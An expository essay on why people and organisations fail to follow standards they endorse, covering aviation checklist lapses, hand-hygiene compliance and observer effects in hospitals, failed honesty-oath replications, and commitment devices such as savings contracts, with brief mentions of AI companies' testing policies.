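# How institutions secure conduct that people endorse but fail to perform: commitment devices, checklists and oversight in aviation, medicine and AI companies

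## Why people fail to do what they think right

People and organisations often fail to meet standards they sincerely hold. A surgical team that believes in counting the swabs before closing a wound may skip the count late in the evening. A company may publish a rule about testing its products, then ship one untested to meet a deadline. Institutions guard against such failures with safeguards such as advance commitments, checklists, second checkers, reporting systems and outside overseers. Aviation and medicine have the longest experience with them. AI companies have begun to adopt similar safeguards, mostly by publishing policies on how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them.

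An airline accident described in *Prospective Memory in Aviation and Everyday Settings* (Dismukes, 2007) shows the basic problem. On the morning of 31 August 1988, Delta Flight 1141, a Boeing 727, was in a long queue for take-off at Dallas-Fort Worth with one engine shut down to save fuel. The crew restarted the engine when they were fourth in line and began their checklists. The controller then unexpectedly told them to move up past the other aircraft, and thirty seconds later he cleared them to take off. The flight engineer, reading the list aloud in a hurry, came to the flaps and slats, the wing surfaces that a large aircraft must extend to get enough lift at low speed. The first officer at once gave the correct answer for an aircraft with its flaps set, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light," but nobody had set them. A warning system that should have alerted the crew had a mechanical fault.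 The aircraft began to climb, stalled and crashed just past the runway, killing 12 passengers and 2 crew members.

Dismukes, a researcher at NASA, counted 27 major airline accidents in the United States between 1987 and 2001 in which crew error played a part. In five of them, the central failure was that very experienced pilots left out a simple step that they knew mattered and had performed thousands of times. In all five, the other pilot missed the omission, and so did the crew when they ran the checklist.

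### Endorsement, lapse, drift and change of mind

Four terms help separate this kind of failure from others that look like it. *Endorsement* is a person's or organisation's considered view that a way of acting is right for them. A *lapse* is a failure to act on a standard the agent still endorses, through forgetting, temptation or pressure. *Drift* is a gradual departure in practice from a standard the agent still professes. A *change of mind* is a considered withdrawal of the endorsement.

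Consider a captain who believes that pilots should look at every switch before answering a checklist item. If she is running late one afternoon and answers an item from memory, that is a lapse, and she would be embarrassed if someone pointed it out. If she looks a little less often each month because the switches are always where she left them, and after two years hardly looks at all but still tells trainees to look, her practice has drifted. If she studies the incident records, decides that one item is useless and writes to the chief pilot asking him to delete it, she has changed her mind, and a safeguard that forced her back to the old practice would override her judgement.

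An observer who sees only one unchecked switch cannot tell these cases apart. The captain may not be able to either. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, describe pilots who "streamline" their checklists for speed. The shortcut rarely has a bad result, so nothing corrects it, and the pilots may not notice that their practice has slipped. (When a whole organisation comes to accept such departures as ordinary, sociologists speak of the normalisation of deviance.)

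A lapse is hardest to tell from a change of mind at the moment of acting. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews evidence that people facing a tempting alternative have second thoughts and talk themselves into an exception. To them, this can feel like reconsidering. Two rough tests are whether the person would have accepted the same reason the day before and whether they still accept it the day after.

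### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety specialists mostly use the vocabulary of the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) classifies errors by intention. If the person did not mean to act, the movement was involuntary and he does not count it as an error. An intended action that does not go as planned is a slip or a lapse. One that goes as planned but does not achieve its aim is a mistake, because the plan was inadequate. *What do family physicians consider an error?* summarises Reason's distinction between slips, which are observable actions that go wrong when attention fails, and lapses, which are internal failures of memory.

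Unlike all of these, violations are deliberate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive makes this distinction in a scheme that *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies to 41 accidents in South Korea. The medical examples below come from Reason, and the cockpit example comes from Dismukes and Berman.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Attention fails during a sound plan | A physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 |
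| Lapse (Reason's sense) | Memory fails during a sound plan | A nurse delivers a dose late |
| Mistake | The plan is inadequate | A junior doctor does not adjust a dose for kidney disease, unaware that the disease requires it |
| Violation | The person knowingly departs from the procedure | A captain runs a checklist without taking out the card |

Reason's definition of "lapse" is narrower than the one given earlier, which also includes slips and violations that go against a person's own standards. "Memory lapse" is a clearer term for what he means.

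Reason (1995) argues in *Understanding adverse events* that the types have different mechanisms and call for different methods of managing risk. Mistakes fall somewhat outside the present subject. The junior doctor did exactly what he thought right, so carrying out his plan more faithfully would not have helped his patient. Mistakes are also harder to find. Reason observes, in a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, that they can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may disagree about them even after someone has spotted them.

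### Four causes

In the clearest lapses, people forget what they meant to do. Memory for intended actions, which psychologists call *prospective memory*, can fail within seconds. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after five seconds. When the experimenters divided participants' attention, 24% forgot.

Even experts forget to do things they intend to do. For *Human Memory and Cockpit Operations*, Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes read 1,299 reports from a voluntary incident-reporting system and found 75 that described memory failures by pilots. In 74 of these the pilot had forgotten to do something, and in the other the pilot had misremembered a piece of information. Dismukes concedes that the sample is skewed, since reporting gives pilots some legal protection and they tend to report the errors that could get them into trouble.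 But his explanation does not depend on the exact proportion. He argues that experts perform each routine step when the preceding step or the view from the window triggers it, rather than by deciding afresh, so if the trigger is missing the step may never come to mind. One airline captain habitually lowered the landing gear of his private aircraft when the runway passed under the wing. On a rare straight-in approach the runway did not pass under the wing, and he landed with the wheels up.

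People who give in to temptation or pressure, unlike those who forget, remember the standard and depart from it anyway. Sheeran and Webb describe conflicts between what people want to do and what they think they should do. One source of these conflicts is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is immediate. At work, people more often depart from the standard because they are in a hurry or a superior is waiting. Haste also causes forgetting, because it reduces attention. The crew of Flight 1141 were rushing, and nothing in Dismukes's account suggests that they chose not to set the flaps.

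Drift is a form of violation, though a gradual one. *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* uses a scheme that separates routine violations, which are habitual rule-bending that an organisation typically tolerates, from exceptional violations, which are atypical and which leaders do not condone. A drifting crew commits routine violations, and individual willpower does little to prevent them because each day the crew is only repeating what it did the day before.

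The remaining cause is the assumption that someone else will act, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Reason's scheme has no separate category for it. A nurse and a doctor may both believe that a patient's allergies should be checked, yet neither checks them because each assumes the other has. Extra safeguards can make this worse by giving each person more reason to think that the check has been done.

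### How large the gap is

Psychologists have measured the gap between intention and behaviour, mainly in studies of health behaviour. One method is to record people's intentions and later record what they do. Sheeran (2002) pooled 422 studies of this kind and found an average correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in intention therefore account for 28% of the variance in behaviour (McDermott, 2016). Conner and Norman's *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (2025) combines later meta-analyses and reports a lower correlation of 0.42.

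To test whether stronger intentions cause people to change their behaviour, which correlations cannot show, Webb and Sheeran (2006) analysed 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* Each experiment randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared the groups' behaviour. Effects are given as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated participant scored higher than about 75% of the untreated group on intention but only about 64% on behaviour, where 50% would mean no effect.

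Later reviews, summarised by Conner and Norman, also find that behaviour changes less than intention, though the gap varies. Across 11 experiments on physical activity, intention rose by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. Across 25 experiments on activity and diet, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. These figures may slightly overstate the effect of intention. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 studies in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20, so some of the benefit must have other causes, such as greater confidence.

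Sheeran and Webb report that people act on their intentions about half the time. Most of the gap between intention and action comes from "inclined abstainers", people who intend to act but do not. Much less of it comes from people who act without having intended to.

It would be wrong to read "half" as a lapse rate, for two reasons. First, some of those who failed to act had changed their minds. Conner and Norman cite a study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and at 0.27 among the rest. Even the higher correlation leaves plenty of room for lapses. Second, exercise and diet are private projects with weak cues and no colleagues watching, whereas airline pilots set their flaps on nearly every flight. The research strongly supports the view that sincere intention is not enough, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting how often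 a trained professional will fail.

### Five families of safeguard

A *commitment device* is an arrangement made in advance that makes it harder or less attractive to depart from one's own plan. It lets people decide before they are tempted, but it does little for those who simply forget. For example, a saver might put money into an account that stays locked until a set date, or a company might announce the conditions under which it will halt a project. *Hard* commitments carry material penalties or remove options, while *soft* ones have only psychological or reputational consequences. Many commitment devices include an *escape clause*, a stated condition under which the person or organization may set the commitment aside.

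The natural remedy for forgetting is a prompt at the moment of action. Nowinski and colleagues say a good prompt must be closely tied to the specific intention, and people must be likely to notice it at the right time. A cockpit voice that calls out "Gear, Gear" meets both conditions. One pilot in their sample started a clock to remind himself to turn off two fuel pumps, but the clock had no alarm, and when he next looked up the tank was empty. People can also prompt themselves with an if-then plan, such as "if I reach the end of the taxiway, then I will check the flaps." *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests of such plans and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the outcome. For people who already agree with a standard, prompts and if-then plans look at least as promising as arguing for the standard again, though the comparison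 is rough.

A second person can *trap* an error, which means noticing and correcting it before it does harm, but only if they actually look. Dismukes and Berman saw pilots answer checklist challenges without looking at the switch, perhaps relying on their memory of having just set it, so the second check merely repeated the first. An *independent check*, which the checker makes without knowing the first person's answer, guards against this but takes more work.

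Some departures from accepted practice become visible only when many records are reviewed together afterwards. Airlines use computers to scan flight recordings for approaches that were too fast or landings that were too heavy, most of which harmed nobody. British railways collected data on trains that passed red signals, and Reason reports that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests that badly placed signals were more to blame than careless drivers. Keeping records also seems to change behaviour directly. Sheeran and Webb cite a meta-analysis of 138 interventions in which getting people to monitor their progress much more often improved their behaviour, with an effect size of 0.40. The effects were larger when participants wrote their progress down or made it public.

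Outside oversight assigns the checking to someone the organisation does not control, such as a regulator, an accident investigator or an auditor. One reason to want this is what Sheeran and Webb call "the Ostrich Problem", in which people avoid checking their bank balances or energy use to keep a good opinion of themselves. Their evidence concerns individuals, but organisations plausibly do the same, with money and reputation as further motives. The most intrusive form of oversight at AI companies is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with access comparable to an employee's.

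### The assumption they share

When used to guard against lapses, all five families rely on the agent to cooperate with the check. The saver opens the locked account voluntarily. The pilot who hears "Gear, Gear" wants to know that the landing gear is still up. People choose to file incident reports, and an auditor learns much more from staff who want the problem found. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer found that if-then plans worked better for people who were highly motivated to reach the goal, as one would expect of a tool that helps people do what they already want to do.

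An agent that does not endorse the standard poses a different and harder problem. A saboteur in the first officer's seat could have said "Fifteen, fifteen, green light" as easily as the man who believed it. Against such an agent, a prompt is useless, a self-report is suspect, and a second checker has to treat the first one's word as possibly false. The remaining options are to verify conduct without relying on the agent's account, impose penalties the agent cannot avoid, or remove the means of doing harm. These measures take more resources, and using them on people who do endorse the standard can damage the willingness to report errors on which less demanding safeguards depend. Anyone designing a safeguard therefore has to judge whether the agent endorses the standard and notice if that changes, since an organisation can stop believing in a commitment long before withdrawing it.

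## Measuring the gap and finding its cause: the case of hand washing

Hospital clinicians know when they should clean their hands and rarely dispute the rule, yet they often fail to follow it. Staff carry infections from one patient to the next on their hands, and rubbing in an alcohol gel takes less than a minute. The World Health Organization (WHO) lists five moments when staff should clean their hands: before touching a patient, before a clean procedure such as inserting a line, after a risk of contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings.

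Before choosing a remedy for a failure like this, a hospital has to measure how often staff do what they endorse and find out why they sometimes don't. Otherwise it may train people who already know the rule, or put up reminders for people who remember it but are in a hurry.

### How often clinicians clean their hands

To measure compliance, an observer counts the moments that call for hand cleaning and calculates the percentage in which staff cleaned their hands. Erasmus and colleagues (2010), in *Systematic review of studies on compliance with hand hygiene guidelines*, reviewed 96 studies from industrialised countries and found a median rate of 40%. A WHO analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* gives a similar average of 38.7%, with rates ranging from 5% to 89% across settings. Hospitals in the same country can also differ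 widely. *Compliance with hand hygiene practices among nursing staff in secondary healthcare hospitals* reports a rate of about 25% across six hospitals in Kuwait, but under 10% in one of them and about 46% in another.

The breakdown in the 2010 review gives some clues to the causes:

| Comparison | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Before patient contact / after it | 21% / 47% |
| Physicians / nurses | 32% / 48% |
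| Intensive care / other settings | 30–40% / 50–60% |

Staff were more than twice as likely to clean their hands after touching a patient as before. Cleaning beforehand protects the patient, whereas cleaning afterwards also protects the clinician, so self-interest may explain part of the difference. Forgetting may explain part of it too, because people are more likely to remember to wash hands that feel dirty. Erasmus and colleagues found that compliance was usually higher for dirty tasks, which fits both explanations. They also found that it was usually lower when staff were busy, which could be an effect of pressure or of forgetting, since haste also makes people forget, as it did on Flight 1141.

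Researchers have put much more work into counting omissions than into explaining them. Only 12 of the 96 studies examined what drives the behaviour, and the 7 that used a theoretical framework reached no clear conclusion. The rates themselves are also shaky. Erasmus and colleagues judged the methods generally weak, and their review included self-reported compliance as well as observed compliance. (Self-reports cause similar trouble in research on surgical checklists.)

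### How being watched changes the figure

Hospitals usually measure compliance by having an auditor watch staff on the ward and take notes. The staff can see the auditor, and people tend to behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the *Hawthorne effect*. Careful counting does not remove this bias. In Kuwait, two observers' counts of the moments that called for hand cleaning differed by less than half a percent, but observers can agree even when their presence has changed how staff behave.

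Srigley and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured how much more often staff clean their hands when an auditor is watching. For eight months, an electronic system in two units of a teaching hospital recorded every use of soap and alcohol rub and tracked where the hospital's auditors were. Staff used a dispenser 3.75 times an hour when an auditor could see it, compared with 1.48 times an hour for dispensers out of the auditor's sight at the same time.

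Auditors standing in busy places could explain that difference, but not why the same dispensers had averaged only 1.07 uses an hour in the week before. Auditors might also arrive at busy times, so the researchers checked the few minutes before each arrival and found a rate of 1.50. All three comparisons point to the auditor as the cause. The increase occurred only in hallways, with no significant change inside patients' rooms. The system counted how often staff cleaned their hands but not how often they should have, so the study shows that they did so more often when watched but doesn't establish their compliance rate.

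*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes a unit in São Paulo where infrared sensors in two intensive care rooms detected both occasions for hand cleaning and the cleaning itself. Human observers recorded compliance of 56% in the first phase of the study and 65% in the second, roughly similar to the sensors' 51% and 71%. When nobody was observing, the sensors recorded 26,421 occasions and compliance of 40%.

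Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020), in *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, found nine studies, mostly of poor quality, that compared routine open audit with another method running at the same time. The median estimate of the effect was 35.6%, but the studies disagreed widely, with the smallest estimate at 4.2% and the largest at 65.3%. The lowest came from intensive care and transplant units, perhaps because staff there are more conscious of infection.

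### A recent measurement in intensive care

The most detailed recent study suggests that intensive care is no exception. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) describes a German intensive care unit that had promoted hand hygiene for many years. The hospital replaced all the unit's dispensers with 45 that reported each use over Wi-Fi, then waited six months for staff to get used to them. A trained student openly observed two rooms on ten mornings, and the researchers compared the dispenser counts from those mornings with counts from the same rooms on mornings without an observer.

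The student recorded compliance of 70%. Staff cleaned their hands 3.9 times per patient per hour on those mornings and 2.6 times on the others. If the work called for hand cleaning equally often on both, then

unobserved compliance = observed compliance × (unobserved uses ÷ observed uses).

Rahe and colleagues report a 24% fall in uses and calculate an unobserved rate of about 53%. Their own counts imply a fall of one third, which would put the rate at about 47%. Either way, the staff probably omitted about half of the hand cleaning they should have done, although the unit's audits had indicated much better results.

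The unit's usual audits, carried out over the years by a hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well, had recorded even higher rates, between 80% and 85%. Staff may comply more when the auditor has more standing, but the specialist and the student observed different shifts, which might also explain the difference.

Being watched did not leave a lasting habit. Rahe and colleagues found that hand cleaning dropped back to its usual level as soon as a session ended. One study in the review by Purssell and colleagues found a slightly slower decline, from 5.7 uses an hour during the audit to 5.6 shortly afterwards and 4.1 an hour later.

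Other ways of measuring also have drawbacks. The WHO advises against covert observation because staff who discover it may come to mistrust and resent the people responsible. Electronic systems avoid most of the observer effect, but Purssell and colleagues note that most cover only three of the WHO's five moments and none can judge whether someone cleaned their hands properly. A human auditor can judge this and correct a colleague on the spot. Hospitals could reasonably use auditors for teaching and rely on electronic dispensers to count how often staff clean their hands. Many hospitals instead publish the auditors' figures as the compliance rate. This falsely reassures the public, and clinicians who know the figures are inflated have little reason to act on them.

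### What the observer effect says about the cause

The difference between watched and unwatched behaviour complicates measurement, but it also helps identify the cause. The German staff improved within minutes of the student's arrival, so they must already have known what to do. The same dispensers were in the same places on watched and unwatched mornings. Ignorance and missing supplies therefore cannot explain the difference, and Rahe and colleagues reasonably conclude that more training is unlikely to close it.

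They also say that unobserved staff "refrained" from what they knew they should do, which suggests a choice, but the data do not show whether staff chose not to clean their hands or forgot. An auditor in the doorway puts social pressure on a nurse who would rather skip the gel and reminds a nurse who has forgotten it. Both would clean their hands more often, and the dispenser would record the same increase in either case.

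Staff used about the same amount of gel each time whether or not anyone was watching (2.9 millilitres against 2.8). Observation affected whether they started, but once they had started they seem to have used the full amount. The failure therefore seems to occur at the start. Staff may have lacked a cue to begin, but the data would look the same if they had decided to skip the step.

A hospital could run a small experiment to test whether staff fail to clean their hands because of forgetting or low motivation. In some rooms, a light or sound at the bedside could remind staff to clean their hands, without tracking who does. In others, the hospital could add no reminder but tell staff that the dispensers record how often each of them cleans their hands. Forgetting would be the likelier cause if compliance rose mainly in the rooms with reminders, and low motivation if it rose mainly in the rooms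 with individual records. Asking staff privately would also help, especially if some doubt that cleaning their hands at a particular moment matters.

### What raises compliance

The WHO recommends a multimodal strategy, one that combines several measures. Hospitals that follow it put alcohol rub where staff treat patients, provide training, display reminders, audit compliance, report the results back and try to build a culture in which people take safety seriously. In the 2010 review, compliance was usually higher where hospitals had introduced alcohol rub, made supplies easy to reach or given staff feedback. The first two make hand cleaning easier, which may matter a good deal for something staff should do many times a day. But these findings are associations from mostly weak studies.

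The German unit had adopted the whole strategy, and just before the study it had given staff extra training and used the dispenser data to place the dispensers better. Rahe and colleagues treat the results as evidence that such measures are not enough, and the unobserved compliance rate of around 50% supports that conclusion. The study does not rule out that the measures helped, because it had no comparison unit without them, and compliance in such a unit might have been much lower.

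Feedback is particularly hard to evaluate because it usually relies on the same open audits that distort the figures. In a study of five hospitals that Purssell and colleagues reviewed, the gap between open and covert audits was 29.7% before staff received feedback and 33.8% afterwards. The increase is small and may be due to chance, but if it is real, feedback improved the audited figure more than it improved everyday practice. Any of these measures could look more effective than it is when researchers evaluate it by open audit, because a ward that has just been through a campaign has more reason to perform well for the auditor.

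Continuous electronic monitoring could give staff feedback on what they do when no auditor is present, much as airlines learn from routine flight recordings. Rahe and colleagues favour it, but say there is still no convincing evidence of long-term benefit or of fewer infections. In *Sustained Health Care–Associated Infection Reduction Among Electronic Hand Hygiene Monitoring System Clients*, Genovesi (2026) reports that infections at 25 hospitals were 47% lower on average in 2024 than before the hospitals installed one such system. Genovesi works for the company that sells it, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospitals. The result justifies running a controlled trial, but it is weak evidence for buying the system.

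### Reminding people of their values

The simplest remedy is to remind people of what they already believe. Experiments on cheating once made this look very promising. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a declaration of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Signing first was supposed to bring ethics to mind before people had a chance to cheat.

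*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) describes the original evidence that signing at the top of a form reduces dishonesty. In two laboratory experiments, participants solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Those who signed at the top overstated their results less than those who signed at the bottom, with effect sizes of 1.05 and 0.53, but the experiments had only 101 and 60 participants. The third study involved 13,488 customers of a car insurer, who had to report their mileage and had an obvious reason to understate it. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom. Governments began to redesign forms to put the signature at the top.

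Three researchers, one of whom had worked on the 2012 paper, then tried to build on the finding but could not reproduce it in five experiments. They and the rest of the 2012 team repeated the first laboratory study with 1,235 people, and again could not reproduce the finding. Across all six studies, with 5,794 participants, no effect was larger than 0.11 in either direction.

The team also noticed that the two groups' odometer readings in the insurance data had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have made almost impossible in so large a sample. They published the data, and in 2021 Data Colada, a blog that examines the reliability of behavioural research, set out strong evidence that someone had fabricated them. The distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, with none above that, whereas real drivers cluster around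 a typical distance. Customers had often rounded their earlier readings to the nearest hundred or thousand, but none seemed to round the later ones. Half of the records were also near-copies of the other half, in a different font. Data Colada could not tell from the data who was responsible. The journal published its notice, *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (2021), that September.

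Another well-known result failed to replicate, though the replication report contained no suggestion of fraud. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely reported that students cheated less on a puzzle task after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after listing ten books they had read at school. Those who could cheat claimed on average 2.77 solved puzzles after the commandments and 4.22 after the books. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a protocol that Mazar, Amir and Ariely had approved. In the main analysis, which covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people, the commandments group claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the books group (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). The result did not depend on how religious the participants were.

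This null result is less decisive than one would expect from the sample size. On the main measure, students who could cheat after listing books claimed to have solved, on average, only 0.15 more puzzles than students who could not cheat, a difference that might be due to chance. If hardly anyone cheated, a reminder had little cheating to prevent. A second analysis compared claims with the number of puzzles other students had verifiably solved, and found a gap that might reflect cheating. But the gap was larger among students who had listed the commandments than among those who had listed books, so this analysis doesn't support the original claim either.

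The failures also don't show that promises are useless, since Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for a signature and expressly make no claim about oaths or honour codes. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports seven preregistered studies and found that written promises to be honest may reduce dishonesty, but only slightly. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced lies that hurt someone else but had little or no effect on lies that benefited both sides. Larger effects tend to come from small samples. In *Collective Honesty?*, 2 of 20 people who signed at the top of a form over-reported their results, compared with 9 of 23 who signed nothing, and the difference would have disappeared if a few people had chosen differently.

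All of these experiments concern people tempted to lie for money, so they have little bearing on forgetting and give no reason to doubt the specific, well-timed prompts that Nowinski and colleagues recommend. A light that comes on as a nurse reaches the bed is that kind of prompt, like the cockpit voice that calls out "Gear, Gear". A poster about the importance of clean hands is more like the Ten Commandments task, because it reminds staff of a value they already hold, often when they have no occasion to act on it.

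### Matching the safeguard to the cause

Some omissions can be fixed without any of the five families of safeguard. If the dispenser is empty or at the wrong end of the room, the hospital should fill it or move it, and if a new employee doesn't know the rule, someone should teach it. For the other causes, the table lists a suggested starting point and the evidence that would count against the diagnosis. Several causes can operate at once, and forgetting and pressure probably both contribute to missed hand washing.

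| Cause of failure | Safeguard to try first | Sign that the diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A prompt at the moment of action | People notice the prompt and still do not act |
| Temptation or pressure | A commitment device that settles the choice in advance | People omit the act just as often when they have time and nothing to gain |
| Drift | Regular review of records against the written standard | Records show no decline from earlier practice |
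| Assuming someone else will act | One named person to do it and an independent check by another | People omit the act just as often when they are alone |
| An organisation's reluctance to find bad news | Outside oversight | Outsiders' unannounced measurements match the organisation's own figures |
| Change of mind | Open review of the standard, with verification that does not rely on people's word | People defend the standard in private and welcome help in meeting it |

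## Binding a decision in advance

People who expect temptation or pressure can decide beforehand what to do and make the decision hard to undo. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release, then plugs their ears with wax. The philosopher Jon Elster made the story the standard illustration of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he cautioned that in many supposed cases of self-binding, including constitutions, some people are binding others. Most rules in organisations also bind other people, since the managers who adopt a rule are rarely the only ones who have to follow it.

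The economist Thomas Schelling collected everyday examples of people binding themselves, such as cutting up credit cards or taking a motel room for the day to get some writing done. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reviews the research that followed. It counts an arrangement as a commitment device only if its main purpose is to help a person carry out a plan that they might otherwise abandon of their own accord. This definition excludes moves against other people, such as the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which was built to deter an enemy.

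Whether something is a commitment device therefore depends on the motive behind it. An opera season ticket is one if the buyer wants to make herself go, but not if she simply likes opera. Companies' public promises are harder to classify because they can both restrain the company and reassure its customers or regulators. A company that made a promise mainly to reassure others has less reason to keep it when nobody is checking.

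Commitments range from hard to soft. Bryan and colleagues illustrate a hard commitment with a savings account that pays no interest if the saver misses a monthly deposit, and a soft one with a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Soft commitments seem to be more common, but Bryan and colleagues found very little satisfactory theory to explain why they work. The theory of hard commitments is much better developed.

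### The present-bias model

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz showed that people's plans stay consistent over time only if they discount the future at a constant rate, so that each further day of delay reduces the value of an outcome by the same proportion. People who give extra weight to today will make plans that they later want to break. The usual way to write this down, which economists call quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is

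value now = u(today) + β × [δ × u(tomorrow) + δ² × u(the day after) + …].

Here *u* is the benefit or cost on a given day, δ is the ordinary discount factor, and β is the weight a person gives to everything later than today. If β is 1, the person has no present bias. The example below sets δ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort on the day and yields 10 units of benefit later, and a person's β is 0.5, so she gives future effort and benefits half weight. A week beforehand, both are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 and she sincerely intends to do the task. On the day, the effort counts in full and the benefit still counts half, so the task is worth (0.5 × 10) − 6 = −1. She skips it, although she has learnt nothing new about the task.

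A penalty for skipping can make her keep to the plan. If the penalty comes later, it counts only half on the day, so a penalty of P makes skipping worth −0.5 × P. Doing the task is worth −1 to her that day, so she does it if P is at least 2. An immediate penalty counts in full, so in this example it only has to be 1, half the size of the delayed one.

Suppose instead that she knows she has a problem but thinks her β is 0.55. She expects doing the task to be worth (0.55 × 10) − 6 = −0.5 on the day, and calculates that a later penalty of 0.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.9, will be enough to make her do it. On the day, doing the task is worth −1 and skipping it is worth about −0.45. She skips it and later incurs the 0.9 penalty, so the device leaves her worse off than she would be without it.

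Someone with even less self-knowledge would have avoided that loss. If she thinks her β is 0.6 or more, she expects to do the task without help, so she doesn't sign a contract and then skips the task without penalty. The people most at risk from commitment contracts are those who know they procrastinate but underestimate how badly.

A larger penalty would be safer, since a penalty of 3 would hold her to the task even if her β were as low as about 0.46. But she may also fail for reasons unrelated to temptation. If there is a one-in-ten chance that illness stops her doing the task, she loses 0.2 on average with a penalty of 2 and 0.3 with a penalty of 3. If she trusts her estimate of β, she will see no reason to accept the extra loss, so she will choose the smallest penalty she believes will work. That penalty will be too small if she overestimates β at all.

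The model also assumes that the earlier plan is right and the later reluctance is a mistake. Observing people's choices is not enough to test this assumption. In an example from Bryan and colleagues, a runner called Rachel signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running on a ten-mile training session. She may have forgotten how much running hurts when she signs, and by the time she wants to walk she may know something she didn't know then. If she has strained a calf, walking is sensible, but she still owes the $1,000. Bryan and colleagues do not say which of her judgments to trust, though they would like economists to use psychological evidence as well as choices. Anyone who writes a commitment for other people faces the same problem when deciding which exceptions to allow.

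### Field trials of commitment contracts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2005) tested a savings account called SEED with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a target balance and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid no extra interest, yet Bryan and colleagues report that 202 people, 28% of those who received the offer, opened one. Savings rose by 81% on average. However, half of the clients made no deposit after the first, and only 6 of the 62 who had set a target amount reached it within a year.

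CARES, a Philippine contract for smokers tested by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, was harsher. Smokers paid money into an account and lost all of it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. The offer raised the quit rate by 3 percentage points overall. If it affected only those who signed, their quit rate rose by about 27 points. But 66% of those who signed failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos.

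A commitment can also work without any penalty. In Save More Tomorrow, a pension scheme designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into their pension, so their take-home pay never falls. They stay enrolled unless they make the effort to leave, which they can do at any time. In the first company to try the scheme, 78% of the employees offered it joined, and four in five of them were still enrolled after the fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate went from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. Employees were not randomly assigned to the scheme, so part of the increase may reflect who chose to join.

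John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, looked most closely at who gains and who loses. Her team surveyed 913 people, nearly all of them women who managed the household budget, in low- and middle-income areas of two Philippine towns. Marketers from a local bank then visited them at home and helped them draw up a savings plan for an expense such as school fees or house repairs. They then offered half of the sample an account that made the plan binding. Clients had to make fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits, and anyone who fell three deposits behind lost the account and paid a penalty to charity. Clients chose the size of the penalty, with a minimum of 150 pesos for small savings goals and 250 for larger ones. Another quarter of the sample were offered an account like SEED, and the remaining quarter received no further offer.

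The table sets out the results of the trials. The figures for the Philippine ones come from John, who also reviewed the earlier studies.

| Trial | Take-up | Average effect | Clients who followed through |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEED savings account | 28% | Savings up 81% | 50% made any deposit after the first |
| CARES smoking contract | 11% | Quitting up 3 points | 34% passed the nicotine test |
| Save More Tomorrow | 78% | Saving rate up from 3.5% to 13.6% (no randomised comparison) | 80% still enrolled at the fourth pay rise |
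| John's instalment account | 27% | Savings up 429 pesos | 45% completed the plan |
| John's withdrawal account | 42% | Savings up 148 pesos | 21% made any deposit after the first |

Over about four months, the offer of an instalment account raised savings by an average of roughly three days' wages per person, including people who declined it. This was almost three times the effect of the SEED-like account. But 55% of those who opened an instalment account defaulted and lost between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

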